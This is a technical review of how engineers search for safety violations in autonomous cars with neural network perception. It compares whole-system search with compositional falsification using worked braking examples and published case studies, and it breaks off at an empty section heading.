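# Searching for safety violations in autonomous systems with neural networks: whole-system search and compositional falsification compared

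## The problem of finding unsafe behaviour in a closed loop

Falsification is the search for a single run of a system that breaks a stated safety requirement. Engineers use it on autonomous cars, aircraft and robots, nearly always in simulation, where a crash does no damage and they can replay it as often as they like. It is especially useful for systems that contain a neural network, because a network learns its behaviour from examples and nobody can check it by reading its rules.

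Control engineers describe an autonomous system in four parts. The plant is the physical thing under control, such as a car with its mass, tyres and brakes. The controller is the software that chooses what the plant does next. Perception turns sensor data, such as camera images, into facts the controller can use, such as the distance to the car in front. The environment is everything else, including the road, the light and other traffic. A neural network can handle perception, control or both, and the learned part is usually called the machine learning (ML) component. The four parts form a closed loop, meaning that the system's outputs change what it senses next. For example, braking changes the car's position, which changes the next image, which changes the braking. An early error can therefore grow or be corrected as the loop repeats.

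### A car, an obstacle and a detector

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and is 60 m from a stationary obstacle. A network examines ten camera images a second. The car brakes at 8 m/s² whenever the network detects the obstacle and holds its speed whenever the network misses it. The car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. That leaves 35 m, which the car covers in 1.75 seconds at 20 m/s. So the car hits the obstacle only if the network misses it for more than 1.75 seconds.

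One missed frame is harmless because it uses up only a tenth of a second, or 2 m of the 35 m to spare. Misses scattered among good frames are no worse, because the car needs 25 m of braking in total however often it releases the brake, and each miss adds at most 2 m (less once the car has slowed). Seventeen missed frames therefore cannot cause a collision in any order, but if the car misses the first eighteen, it travels 36 m before braking, has 24 m left, and hits the obstacle at 4 m/s.

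A network's error rate, the share of test images it gets wrong, does not show whether the errors occur in consecutive frames. Two cars could have detectors that each miss the obstacle in 5% of frames. If the first car's misses are independent, the chance of eighteen in a row is 0.05¹⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. If the second car's detector works perfectly except on low trailers, which it misses in every frame, and one approach in twenty involves a low trailer, that car crashes once in twenty approaches.

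Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, worked through a realistic version of the case, with a stopped car ahead, a speed limit of 40 km/h and a detector that processed ten lidar scans a second (lidar measures distance with laser light). Their system included a tracker, which remembers objects the detector has already found and dropped the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses. Using physics and simulation, they found that in the worst case interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five more frames, led to a crash, so a crash needed at least 14 misses. On KITTI, a public set of driving data, the detector missed the car ahead in about 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of 14 or more during one approach was at most about 1 in 10,000. Most of that figure came from crowded scenes, where the detector did slightly better but the allowance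 for sampling error was wide because the test data held only 67 such frames.

Salay and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their independence assumption. If a car looks unusual, a miss in one frame probably means misses in the following frames too. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) lists weather and illumination among the causes of perception errors, and these conditions also last much longer than a tenth of a second.

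In offline (or open-loop) testing, engineers run a network on recorded data and compare its outputs with the correct ones, and the outputs have no effect on the next image. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared this with closed-loop testing of automated driving. Large offline errors always led to severe safety violations, but offline tests missed many of the violations that appeared in the loop, so a good offline score is only weak evidence that a system is safe.

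In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) compared the offline errors of 82 driving models with how well each model drove in simulation on a benchmark of 36 routes. The best existing offline metric had a correlation of about 0.61 with the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for collisions and other infractions. A metric favoured in earlier work reached only 0.22. Giving more weight to errors where the network was uncertain raised the best correlation to 0.69. A correlation of that size is useful for choosing between models but hardly enough to declare one safe. All 82 models were variants of one basic design, so the figures could differ for a more varied set.

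The direction of a prediction error can matter more than its size. In *AirPlayground* (2026), a benchmark for aerial navigation, two groups of cases had similar average prediction errors, but the collision rate was 37.2% in the group where the errors took the aircraft closer to an obstacle and 13.1% in the group where they took it further away. Some offline metrics are also misleading. According to the review of earlier work in *LaWanle* (2026), the usual measure of distance between predicted and actual paths on nuScenes, a much-used driving dataset, favours a model that simply extrapolates the car's present motion. Standard scores still have some value. In the experiments in *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety metric for perception, good standard scores coincided with safe perception in most scenarios, but in some the perception was unsafe despite good scores.

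### The falsification problem

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, give a formal definition. A model is a triple M = (S, U, sim), where S is the set of possible states, U is the set of possible inputs, and sim is a simulator that takes the current state and input and returns the state one short time step later. An initial state s(t₀) and a sequence of inputs u(t₀), …, u(tₙ) together produce a trace, the record of the whole run. A specification, φ, is a precise statement of what every trace must satisfy. The falsification problem is then:

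*Given M and φ, find an initial state s(t₀) and inputs u(t₀), …, u(tₙ) whose trace violates φ.*

Such an initial state and input sequence form a counterexample. The braking car's state is its gap to the obstacle and its speed, initially 60 m and 20 m/s. The inputs are camera images, and φ requires the gap to stay above zero. Any image sequence in which the detector misses the obstacle for the first 18 frames is a counterexample.

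Searching pixel by pixel for images that lead to unsafe behaviour is impractical. A colour image of 1000 × 600 pixels contains 1.8 million colour values with 256 levels each, so, as Dreossi and colleagues calculate, there are 256^(1,800,000) possible images. This number has more than four million digits, and nearly all of the images would look like static. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues also point out in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* that the camera's images depend on the car's position, which depends on everything the car has done so far. A tester therefore cannot choose a realistic stream of images without running the simulation. Instead, testers describe a scene, meaning the surroundings and the starting state, with a limited set of values, such as the position of the obstacle and the brightness of the light. They search over these values, and the simulator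 produces the images.

Even if a tester replaces every image with the detector's yes-or-no output, a five-second run at ten frames a second has 2⁵⁰ possible output sequences, about 10¹⁵. This number grows exponentially with the length of the run. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) call this growth the biggest drawback of optimising over complete runs.

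A counterexample shows that the system can fail, at least in the simulator, but an unsuccessful search does not rule out failure. Doing so requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every possible run. Verification needs a model of the system's internals, and Corso and colleagues note that it often scales poorly to large problems because it has to consider all possible executions.

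Estimating the probability of failure is another separate task. Statistical model checking does this from many simulated runs whose conditions occur as often as they would in reality. If one run in a thousand fails, 3,000 random runs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, so 3,000 runs without a failure are decent evidence that the true rate is below one in a thousand. A falsifier's runs do not directly support that calculation, because its search is directed towards failures and the runs are therefore not a representative sample. The recent textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, also treats falsification, probability estimation and formal methods as distinct topics.

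### Signal temporal logic and robustness

To check a specification automatically, a program needs it in a formal language. The most common choice for these systems is signal temporal logic (STL), which expresses requirements on measured quantities over time. Its smallest formulas are predicates of the form μ(x) > 0, where x stands for the measured quantities and μ is any function of them. Larger formulas use "not", "and" and "or", along with operators that refer to time. "Always" (written G or □) requires a formula to hold at every moment of an interval. "Eventually" (F or ◇) requires it to hold at some moment. "Until" (U) requires one formula to hold at least until another becomes true. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and, at the same moment, less than 100 feet apart vertically. With d for the gap in metres, the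 requirement on the braking car over ten seconds is

G[0,10] (d > 0).

A run either satisfies this formula or violates it. Robustness measures how far the run is from a violation, and is negative if the violation has happened. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, developed the idea for a closely related logic. They show two signals that both obey the rule "after a drop below −10, rise above 10 within two time units", but one obeys it so narrowly that a little noise would make it break the rule. They define a signal's robustness as the size of the disturbance it can tolerate before it changes from satisfying the formula to violating it, or the reverse. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, defined a version for STL.

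Falsification tools compute robustness with recursive rules. The three that matter most here are:

- For a predicate μ(x) > 0 at time t, the robustness is the value μ(x(t)).
- For "φ₁ and φ₂", it is the smaller of the two robustness values.
- For "always φ", it is the smallest robustness of φ at any moment in the interval.

"And" and "always" take the smallest value, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) gives the example of requiring that x always exceed 3. The robustness of this requirement is the minimum of x₀ − 3, x₁ − 3 and so on through the interval. A robustness of exactly zero does not show whether the requirement is met. Fainekos and Pappas prove that rules of this kind never overstate the true margin.

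We compare two runs of the braking car in a simulator that lets it pass through the obstacle, so the gap can become negative. In run A the detector misses the obstacle for the first half second. The car covers 10 m before it brakes and 25 m while braking, and stops 25 m short of the obstacle. The gap is smallest when the car stops, so the robustness is 25. In run B the detector misses the obstacle for the first two seconds. The car covers 40 + 25 = 65 m and stops 5 m past the obstacle, so the robustness is −5.

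Adding a speed limit shows how the rule for "and" affects robustness. Suppose the car must always keep d > 0 and v < 22, where v is its speed in m/s. The car starts at 20 m/s, so the smallest value of 22 − v is 2. Run B still has a robustness of −5, but Run A now has a robustness of 2, the smaller of 25 and 2. So does every run in which the detector recovers within 1.65 seconds, which means that robustness no longer reflects Run A's 25 m gap. This happens because the rule compares metres with metres per second. Corso and colleagues discuss the obvious remedy of rescaling each quantity by its range, but often nobody knows the range in advance.

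### Turning the search into a minimisation

If each run returns only pass or fail, a pass gives no guidance on which inputs to try next, whereas a robustness value can. For example, let τ be the time in seconds for which the detector misses the obstacle at the start of the run. Under the simple requirement d > 0, the robustness is 35 − 20τ. It is 25 at τ = 0.5 and 15 at τ = 1, so the search can move towards a violation by increasing τ. Falsification thus becomes a minimisation problem, in which the search varies the inputs to lower the robustness and stops as soon as it falls below zero. Real systems are harder to search because the robustness can have flat stretches, as it does with the speed limit above, and many local minima, where every small change to the inputs raises the robustness even though a violation exists elsewhere.

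**Random sampling** draws inputs at random, simulates each one and checks the result, without using the slope. If a fraction p of the inputs leads to a violation, finding one takes 1/p simulations on average, which is practical when p is one in ten but impractical when it is one in a million. The method assumes nothing about the system, and any number of computers can share the work, so it is the natural baseline for more sophisticated methods. Dreossi and colleagues refine it by using low-discrepancy sequences, which spread the points more evenly than random draws do.

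Bayesian optimisation uses more computation to choose each simulation so that it can run fewer of them. After every run it updates a surrogate model, a quick-to-compute approximation of how robustness depends on the inputs. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted robustness and an uncertainty for every untried input. The search then simulates an input with low predicted robustness or high uncertainty. This can work well when simulations are slow and there are few inputs, but it relies on assumptions, chiefly that similar inputs give similar robustness. Elimelech and colleagues warn that testers often choose these assumptions for ease of computation, and that performance can drop sharply on complex specifications.

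**Evolutionary search** keeps a population of inputs. In each generation it favours those with the lowest robustness, combines pairs of them into new inputs, and makes random changes to some. For example, it might combine the dim light from one braking scene with the oddly shaped obstacle from another. The method is not guaranteed to converge, but Corso and colleagues report that it can be effective in very large input spaces and cite its use on collision avoidance among several aircraft. It also handles discrete choices, such as the type of obstacle, and can use any score the tester chooses in place of robustness.

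**Tree search** builds runs piece by piece, simulating a short stretch, storing the state at the end, and later returning to that state to try a different disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a swerve by another driver. Many runs can share a beginning, which saves simulation. A common version is the rapidly exploring random tree, a technique from robot motion planning. Dreossi, Dang and colleagues guide such a tree with STL robustness and a measure of how well it has covered the possible states. The simulator must be able to restart from a stored state, and very long runs can require enormous trees. Tree search of this kind also relies on disturbances that arrive during the run, so it does not suit tests in which the tester fixes the whole scene at the start. Reinforcement learning is a related method in which a program learns by trial and error which disturbances to apply in each state,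 and stores what it learns as a policy instead of a tree.

### Two strategies, and how to compare them

Whole-system search applies algorithms like these to the complete closed loop. It runs each candidate scene through the simulator, the network and the controller, and uses the resulting behaviour to choose the next scene. The system can be a black box, meaning the tester knows only its inputs and outputs.

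Compositional falsification analyses the ML component separately from the rest of the system. The first analysis replaces the component with a simple stand-in to find the region of uncertainty, the conditions in which the component's mistakes could determine whether the system is safe. The second looks for inputs in that region on which the real network makes mistakes. A simulation of the complete system then checks whether those mistakes cause a safety violation. Dreossi and colleagues treat the system as a gray box, in which the tester knows some internal parts, rather than a white box, in which the tester has the full model.

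For the braking car, whole-system search would vary the obstacle and the light and measure how the final gap changes. A compositional method could start from the 1.75-second margin and then look for obstacles that the detector misses for that long.

One property that matters in comparing the strategies is scalability, meaning how the simulation effort needed to find a counterexample changes as the search gains dimensions, the runs get longer or the network gets larger. Elimelech and colleagues measure effort by the total length of simulation because detailed simulators take a lot of computation to run. This measure also accounts for the simulation that tree search saves by reusing stretches of earlier runs, which a count of runs would not, but it leaves out the computation needed to analyse a network on its own.

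Flexibility is the range of systems, specifications and networks that a method accepts. A method may need access to the simulator's internal state, or may work only when the network is an image classifier. It may also handle only certain kinds of specification. The tree searches that Elimelech and colleagues review can detect a collision, since the violation shows up partway through a run, but they do not suit a requirement that the car eventually reach its destination, because an unfinished run has not yet violated it.

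## Case studies of compositional falsification

Dreossi and colleagues introduced compositional falsification in a 2017 conference paper and added a second case study in a longer journal version in 2019. They observed that if the image classifier in an emergency braking system never made a mistake, the car's starting speed and its distance from the obstacle would determine whether it stops in time, so nobody would need to search the images. The method begins with this simpler system, with a perfect classifier.

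### The region of uncertainty

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, set out the method as a loop:

1. Replace the ML component with a perfect classifier, which labels every image correctly. Find the starting conditions from which this version of the system satisfies the specification, and call them U⁺.
2. Replace the component with a classifier that labels every image wrongly, and find the safe starting conditions again. Call them U⁻.
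3. Subtract U⁻ from U⁺. What remains is the region of uncertainty, where the system is safe if the classifier is always right and unsafe if it is always wrong.
4. Search for images that match conditions in this region and that the real network misclassifies.
5. Simulate the complete system, with the real network, on those images. A violation is a counterexample. If there is none, revise the region and return to step 4.

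The loop continues until it reaches an answer or the tester runs out of resources. Conditions outside U⁺ are unsafe even with perfect perception, so a better network would not make them safe.

For the braking car from the previous section, the subtraction rules out only the starts from which the car would crash even with a perfect classifier. Suppose the car starts at v m/s, D metres from the obstacle, and brakes at 8 m/s² as before. With a perfect classifier it stops within v²/16 metres, so it is safe whenever D is larger than that. With an always-wrong classifier it never brakes and hits the obstacle from any distance. The region of uncertainty is therefore every start with D > v²/16.

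If the car also has a radar that applies the brakes at 30 m regardless of the camera's output, the car with the always-wrong classifier stops in time when v²/16 is below 30, which means at any speed below 21.9 m/s. A start at 20 m/s drops out of the region, because the car stops 5 m short even with that classifier. A start at 24 m/s, 60 m from the obstacle, stays in the region. With perfect perception the car stops 24 m short, but with the always-wrong classifier it begins braking at 30 m, needs 36 m to stop, and hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s. The method narrows the search most when the rest of the system has a backup of this kind.

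Dreossi and colleagues found the safe sets with Breach, a Matlab toolbox that simulates a model from many starting points and checks each trace against an STL formula. The boundaries of the region are therefore estimates. In the journal version, they note that the same scheme could prove safety if a verifier could handle both simplified systems, and if some systematic procedure could cover the whole region between them.

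### Finding the images that a network gets wrong

The region of uncertainty consists of speeds and distances, but the network takes pictures as input. Dreossi and colleagues connect the two with a program they call the ML analyser. The user picks a few properties of the scene, scales each from 0 to 1, and supplies a function γ that turns any combination of values into a picture. In the braking study the properties were a car's sideways position, its distance from the camera and the brightness, so the search space was a cube. The picture γ(0, 0, 0) is dark, with a nearby car on the left, and γ(1, 1, 1) is bright, with a distant car on the right. All the pictures had the same desert road as background.

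The analyser then builds an approximation of the network over the cube that takes little compute to run. It chooses some points, renders an image for each, runs the network on the images, and interpolates between the outputs. It then compares the approximation with the network on a new set of points and, if they differ too often, adds samples and repeats. The finished approximation, called a surrogate model, indicates where the network is likely to miss the car.

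Dreossi and colleagues sampled with lattices and Halton sequences, two low-discrepancy methods. Along one axis, a Halton sequence can run 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, so new points keep landing in the wider gaps. Random points cluster and leave holes, and a sampler can miss a small group of errors that falls in a hole.

Dreossi and colleagues mapped two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, using 1,000 lattice points and linear interpolation. On 300 random test pictures, the map for AlexNet disagreed with the network on 26 (a rate of 0.0867), and the map for Inception-v3 disagreed on 52 (0.1733). These figures measure the maps' accuracy, not the networks'. Inception-v3 classified more of the pictures correctly than AlexNet, though its map was wrong twice as often. Its map may have been worse because its errors were more scattered, and interpolation handles isolated errors poorly.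 The analysis found one such error at (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589), surrounded by correct answers. AlexNet did better on cars in either lane than on cars in the middle of the road, and Dreossi and colleagues suggest that its training set had too few pictures of cars in the middle.

A poor map cannot create a false counterexample, because the final simulation uses the real network. It can waste simulations on pictures that the network classifies correctly. Worse, it can miss pictures that the network misclassifies, so nobody simulates them.

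### The emergency braking study

The first case study used a model of a car in Simulink, a program for simulating control systems. The car approached a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 m away, and the specification required the gap to stay above zero. A radar measured the gap within 30 m. Beyond that range the system relied on the camera. If the classifier detected a vehicle, the braking system entered a warning mode in which the driver should brake, and it braked automatically if the driver did not. Classifier mistakes could therefore matter only at gaps of more than 30 m.

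AlexNet's map showed misses for cars near the middle of the road (sideways positions from 0.4 to 0.5) at a brightness of 0.2. Dreossi and colleagues chose starting conditions in the region of uncertainty, drew pictures to match, and ran the complete model. They report six of these candidates:

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting gap (m) | Robustness | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | collision |
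| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | collision |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | collision |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | safe |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | safe |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | safe |

The safe candidates show why the final simulation is necessary. The region is defined so that a classifier that stayed wrong throughout the run would cause a collision from any of these starting points. In the safe runs, the classifier's output presumably became correct early enough to avoid a collision.

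Dreossi and colleagues also moved the other vehicle within the picture while keeping speed, distance and brightness the same. For the start at 27 mph and 45 m, moving it from the middle of the road to the right raised the robustness from −23.86 to 9.09. For the start at 31 mph and 56 m, moving it to the left raised the robustness from −24.38 to 12.41. Since only the vehicle's position changed, these results are the best evidence in the study that the network's mistakes caused the collisions.

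The sizes of the negative values are harder to interpret. A robustness of −24.60 means the simulated car went almost 25 m past the obstacle. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 25 mph stops in about 8 m, and the radar had a range of 30 m. The modelled system must have braked much later or more gently, so the results are weak evidence of how a modern car would behave.

The isolated Inception-v3 error did not affect the outcome, although a test of the network alone would have recorded it as a failure. The image showed a vehicle 4.88 m away, well inside the radar's range, so the classifier's answer had no effect on the braking. From that distance the car collided at any starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, as it did with perfect perception. All the counterexamples in the study came from AlexNet.

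The reported pairs of distances and picture coordinates (40 m with 0.2, 56 m with 0.28) imply that the distance coordinate is the distance in metres divided by 200. The gaps at which a camera error could cause a crash, 30 to 60 m, therefore span only 0.15 to 0.30, and an even sample of the whole cube puts about 150 of its 1,000 points there. Sampling only the relevant distances, as the method recommends, would have put all 1,000 in that range, nearly seven times as many.

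### The cow study

For the journal version, Dreossi and colleagues modified a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. The car followed a fixed path while a small neural network classified each camera image as containing a cow or not. When the network detected a cow, the system braked until the car stopped. The network had eight layers and took images of 128 × 128 pixels. The researchers trained it on 800 road images and tested it on another 200, of which it classified 95% correctly.

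They varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 m in either direction, its rotation, and the strength of red in the image. They sampled this space with a Halton sequence and with a regular grid, and found a cluster of errors in one corner. They also found an isolated error far from the cluster. They then ran some of the misclassified scenes in the simulator, and the car hit the cow in most of them.

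This study skipped the perfect and always-wrong classifiers, so it never computed a region of uncertainty. Of the two case studies, only the emergency braking model tests that region. This study looked for the network's errors first and then checked whether they caused collisions. That order worked well here because the network alone triggered the brakes, with no radar to compensate, so a lasting failure to see a cow in the car's path was bound to cause a collision. In a system with more backups, many errors found this way would probably be harmless, like the Inception-v3 error at 4.88 m.

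### What the method needs from the system

Dreossi and colleagues define the method for a binary classifier, which has two possible answers, and say that this involves no loss of generality. However, "always wrong" fully determines the output only when there are two answers. With three or more, there are several ways to be wrong, and a network that estimates a distance or a steering angle can be wrong in infinitely many ways. A tester could instead choose errors by the direction of their effect. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) does this for perception errors, grouping a distance estimate that is too long with a complete miss because both make a dangerous situation look safe. For a steering network, however, whether left or right is the dangerous direction depends on the scene.

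The user also has to build the image function by hand. In the braking study, this included deciding how a distance in metres corresponds to a position in the picture. Dreossi and colleagues note that a simulator or image renderer could provide this link instead. Either way, the analyser finds only errors that the chosen properties can express. Searching a cube of position, distance and brightness cannot show how the network handles rain, pedestrians or a second vehicle.

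Adding such properties rapidly increases the number of sample points needed. With three properties, 1,000 points give about ten values for each. The same spacing takes a million points with six properties and ten billion with ten. Low-discrepancy sampling does not remove this growth. Dreossi and colleagues suggest adaptive sampling, and a sensitivity analysis to find which properties are most likely to change the network's answer.

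Finally, the tester must be able to split the system. This was easy in the Simulink model because the camera supplied a single yes-or-no answer and mattered only at distances beyond 30 m. Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge that real vehicles combine data from cameras, lidar and radar before deciding what is there, and that the method would have to scale up substantially for industrial use. A network that turns images directly into steering and braking commands is even harder to split. To build the perfect version, the tester would need to know the correct command in every situation, which would require a controller that already drives safely.

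### Whether an always-wrong classifier is the worst case

The region of uncertainty depends on the assumption that no classifier does more harm than one that is always wrong. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia write that U⁺ is "expected" to contain U⁻, and that the region includes "all environment behaviors that could lead to a system-level failure" when the component malfunctions. The assumption holds for some systems. If an obstacle is in view from the start, every additional miss makes the braking car travel further, so missing it in every frame is the worst outcome. But in other cases, a detector that is right some of the time is more dangerous than one that is always wrong.

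Suppose the braking car is 60 m from a junction and travelling at 20 m/s, and a van will block its path between 4 and 5 seconds from now. With a perfect detector, the car stops 35 m before the junction. With a detector that never detects the van, the car reaches the junction after 3 seconds and, because it is 5 m long, clears the van's path a quarter of a second later. But if the detector detects the van for one second and then loses it, the car slows to 12 m/s over the first 16 m, covers the other 44 m at that speed, and hits the van after 4.7 seconds. The method never searches this starting state, because the car is safe with both of the first two detectors and the state therefore lies outside the region of uncertainty.

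The opposite mistake can occur at a similar junction. Suppose the car starts only 20 m away and the van is in its path from 1.3 to 2.3 seconds. A car with perfect detection brakes, cannot stop in time, and hits the van after 1.4 seconds, whereas one that fails to detect the van gets through before it arrives. The 2017 algorithm returns every start that is unsafe with a perfect classifier as a counterexample, without simulating the real network, so it would return this one even if the real network missed the van and the car avoided the crash.

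The fatal crash of an Uber test vehicle in Arizona in March 2018 involved a real case of flickering perception. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, as she pushed a bicycle, and tracked her from then on. But its label for her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each change, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, and it often treated her as stationary and out of the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep this history. When the label stayed at "vehicle" or "bicycle" for long enough, the software also wrongly predicted that she would travel along the next lane, so the crash is not a clear example of flicker being worse than a steady error.

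False alarms cause a different problem, because a classifier that is literally always wrong also reports obstacles on an empty road, and this can protect the car. Suppose the braking car starts 100 m from an obstacle that comes into view at 60 m. With the always-wrong classifier, an immediate false alarm stops the car after 25 m, and it stays there. With a classifier that is right about the empty road and then misses the obstacle, the car hits it. But the car is safe with both the always-wrong and the perfect classifier, so this start is also outside the region. The Simulink study avoided the problem because every picture contained a vehicle, and an always-wrong classifier therefore never detected anything.

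False alarms can also cause harm if another driver is following closely. Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) treats unnecessary braking as a comfort issue, whereas Salay and colleagues count both misses and false alarms close to the car as potentially hazardous. Reports from the road partly support both views. In *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), the US road-safety regulator NHTSA listed 347 reports of possible false braking in Daimler trucks, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler said the great majority of false activations were very brief. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA investigated unexpected braking in a group of nearly 695,000 Teslas and found little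 safety risk. NHTSA distinguished this fault from emergency braking.

Such faults need not involve a neural network. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* traces the false braking behind a November 2026 truck recall to a wrongly saved radar setting. A falsifier can find false braking only if the specification covers it. Both Berkeley case studies required only that the car not hit what was in front of it, so a car that braked constantly for no reason would have passed.

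A more reliable region would account for every pattern of errors. For a pattern e of right and wrong answers, let U(e) be the set of starts from which the system is safe. The region should contain every start in U⁺ that lies outside U(e) for at least one e. It always includes the original region, because "always wrong" is one of the patterns, and the two are equal if an extra mistake can never make the system safer. Checking every pattern is impractical, but a tester could try a few realistic ones, such as losing an object halfway through an approach. Salay and colleagues define "misperception patterns" over whole drives as well as single frames, so their terms are suitable for describing these errors.

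### Comparison with whole-system search

Neither case study compared the method with whole-system search. The studies show that compositional falsification can find counterexamples, but not that it finds them with less simulation.

Either approach could make some of the apparent saving. The image function reduces the search space from all possible images to three numbers, and a whole-system search can use that function too. In the Simulink study, such a search would have varied four numbers: the speed, the distance, the sideways position of the other vehicle and the brightness. Breach could have minimised robustness over those four directly, and VerifAI, a later toolkit from Berkeley, supports this kind of search over complete systems.

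Splitting the system also saves effort by discarding starts where the network's output makes no difference and by testing the network on single pictures instead of complete runs. Elimelech and colleagues suggest counting how many times a search has to evaluate the network. On that measure, testing 1,000 single pictures is equivalent to 20 five-second runs at ten frames a second. A random whole-system search would need more than 20 runs on average to find a violation if fewer than one start in 20 led to one, so the compositional method could need far fewer network evaluations when violations are rare. However, it also has to compute the two safe sets, which takes many simulations, although these need neither images nor the network.

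## A controlled experiment on searching whole scenes

Elimelech and colleagues measured how much computation whole-system search takes on a simulated car that steers around obstacles. The ACM journal version of their paper (March 2026) compares eight ways of finding a collision by counting the scenes each search tried and the control loops it simulated. In each control loop, the car scans its surroundings, the network chooses a command, and the simulator moves the car, so the network runs once per loop. All eight searches treat the network as a black box.

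### Why the search varies the scene

Let x be the car's state (its position, heading, steering angle and speed) and e its environment. The closed loop then consists of three relations:

z = h(x, e),  u = g(z),  dx/dt = f(x, u, e).

The sensor h produces a scan z, the network g turns the scan into a command u, and f describes how the car moves. Because z depends on x, a tester cannot write down a realistic 31st scan without simulating the car's reaction to the first 30. If the tester drew the scans at random, obstacles would appear, jump and vanish between them, and the tester would learn little from a crash about how the car behaves on a track.

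Many falsification tools nevertheless take a signal as the test input. Elimelech and colleagues accept this for systems where the signal comes from outside and can vary freely, such as the position of the lead car in a test of adaptive cruise control, or wind direction. For a car that steers by lidar, they make the scene the input and treat the scans as part of the simulation's output.

Elimelech and colleagues divide the environment into parameters and elements. Parameters, such as the shape and width of the track, affect the whole run. Elements, such as obstacles, are visible only from nearby. A scene can contain any number of elements, but most optimisers need a fixed number of variables. Elimelech and colleagues cite earlier work that used scenes as test inputs, including VerifAI. Their main contribution is a new way of searching the scenes.

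### Meta-planning

The method is called meta-planning because it uses a robot path planner to search through simulations instead of robot positions. It builds a tree in which each node holds a scene, the car's complete run in that scene, and all the scans from that run. To add a node, the search takes an existing scene, changes some of its obstacles, and simulates the car again. It stops when a run violates the specification. The final scene and its run are the counterexample, so the route through the tree doesn't matter.

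Tuncali and Fainekos (2019), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, used ordinary tree search, storing states partway through a run and varying the paths of surrounding vehicles. Meta-planning changes the scene between finished runs, so it also works with obstacles that never move and can check whether the car reached its destination. The specification for the car includes such a requirement:

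F(car is in the end zone) ∧ G(car touches no obstacle) ∧ G(car stays off the shoulders).

The planner that Elimelech and colleagues recommend is the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT). Each round has two steps:

1. Choose a node to extend. In 80% of rounds, this is the node whose run came closest to failure, judged by the smallest distance between the car and any obstacle or shoulder. In the other 20%, the search draws a random scene and extends the node most similar to it, so that the tree also spreads into unexplored parts of the space.
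2. Change the scene. The search picks one, two or three obstacles at random and shifts each by random noise with a standard deviation of 2 units of distance.

The full version of the planner measures similarity by the obstacles' positions and the area between the two cars' paths, so it has to simulate each random scene to obtain a path. A simplified version compares only the obstacles and skips that simulation. The paper's pseudocode selects the node with the largest distance in both kinds of round, presumably by mistake, so the paper's text is the better guide for reimplementing the method.

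### Re-simulating only what has changed

Suppose the car drives at 0.4 units per second along a straight track 20 units long, with one control loop per second, so a complete run takes 50 loops. The lidar has a range of 2 units, and the search moves an obstacle from 15 units along the track to 14.

The scans in the old and new scenes are identical until the car comes within 2 units of the obstacle's new position, which happens at 12 units, after 30 loops. Identical scans lead to identical commands, so the first 30 loops of the new run are the same as before. The simulator can restore the car's state at that point and run only the last 20 loops, which saves 60% of the work. Moving an obstacle from 4 units to 15 saves much less. The scans differ once the car has travelled 2 units, or five loops, because the old obstacle is missing, so the other 45 loops have to run again.

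To find the restart point, the search goes through the stored states of the old run, generates the scan that the car would receive from each state in the new scene, and stops at the first scan that differs from the old one. This check doesn't run the network or simulate the car's physics. If the tester knows the sensor's range, simple geometry can replace the scans, as in the example. Without such a shortcut, a camera-based system would save less computation, because the check has to render the images again, and rendering can be a large part of the total. A count of control loops does not include this rendering.

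Reusing part of an earlier run also requires a simulator and a controller that can both save a state and continue from it, as Tuncali and Fainekos point out for their own method. Changes to the scene must also be local. Dimmer light would alter the first camera image and leave nothing to reuse, so Elimelech and colleagues change only the obstacles. Their simulations contain no sensor or steering noise, so a repeated run is always identical.

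Testers were already reusing the shared beginnings of runs. *Simulation Based Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Nazaria, 2018) describes tools that store intermediate states in Simulink and simulate the common beginning of several scenarios only once. Those tools start from a complete list of scenarios, each a sequence of disturbances, and compare the sequences to find common beginnings. Two tracks with different obstacles have no common beginning of that kind, but meta-planning finds a shared beginning by checking when the difference first appears in the scans.

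### Eight searches on three tracks

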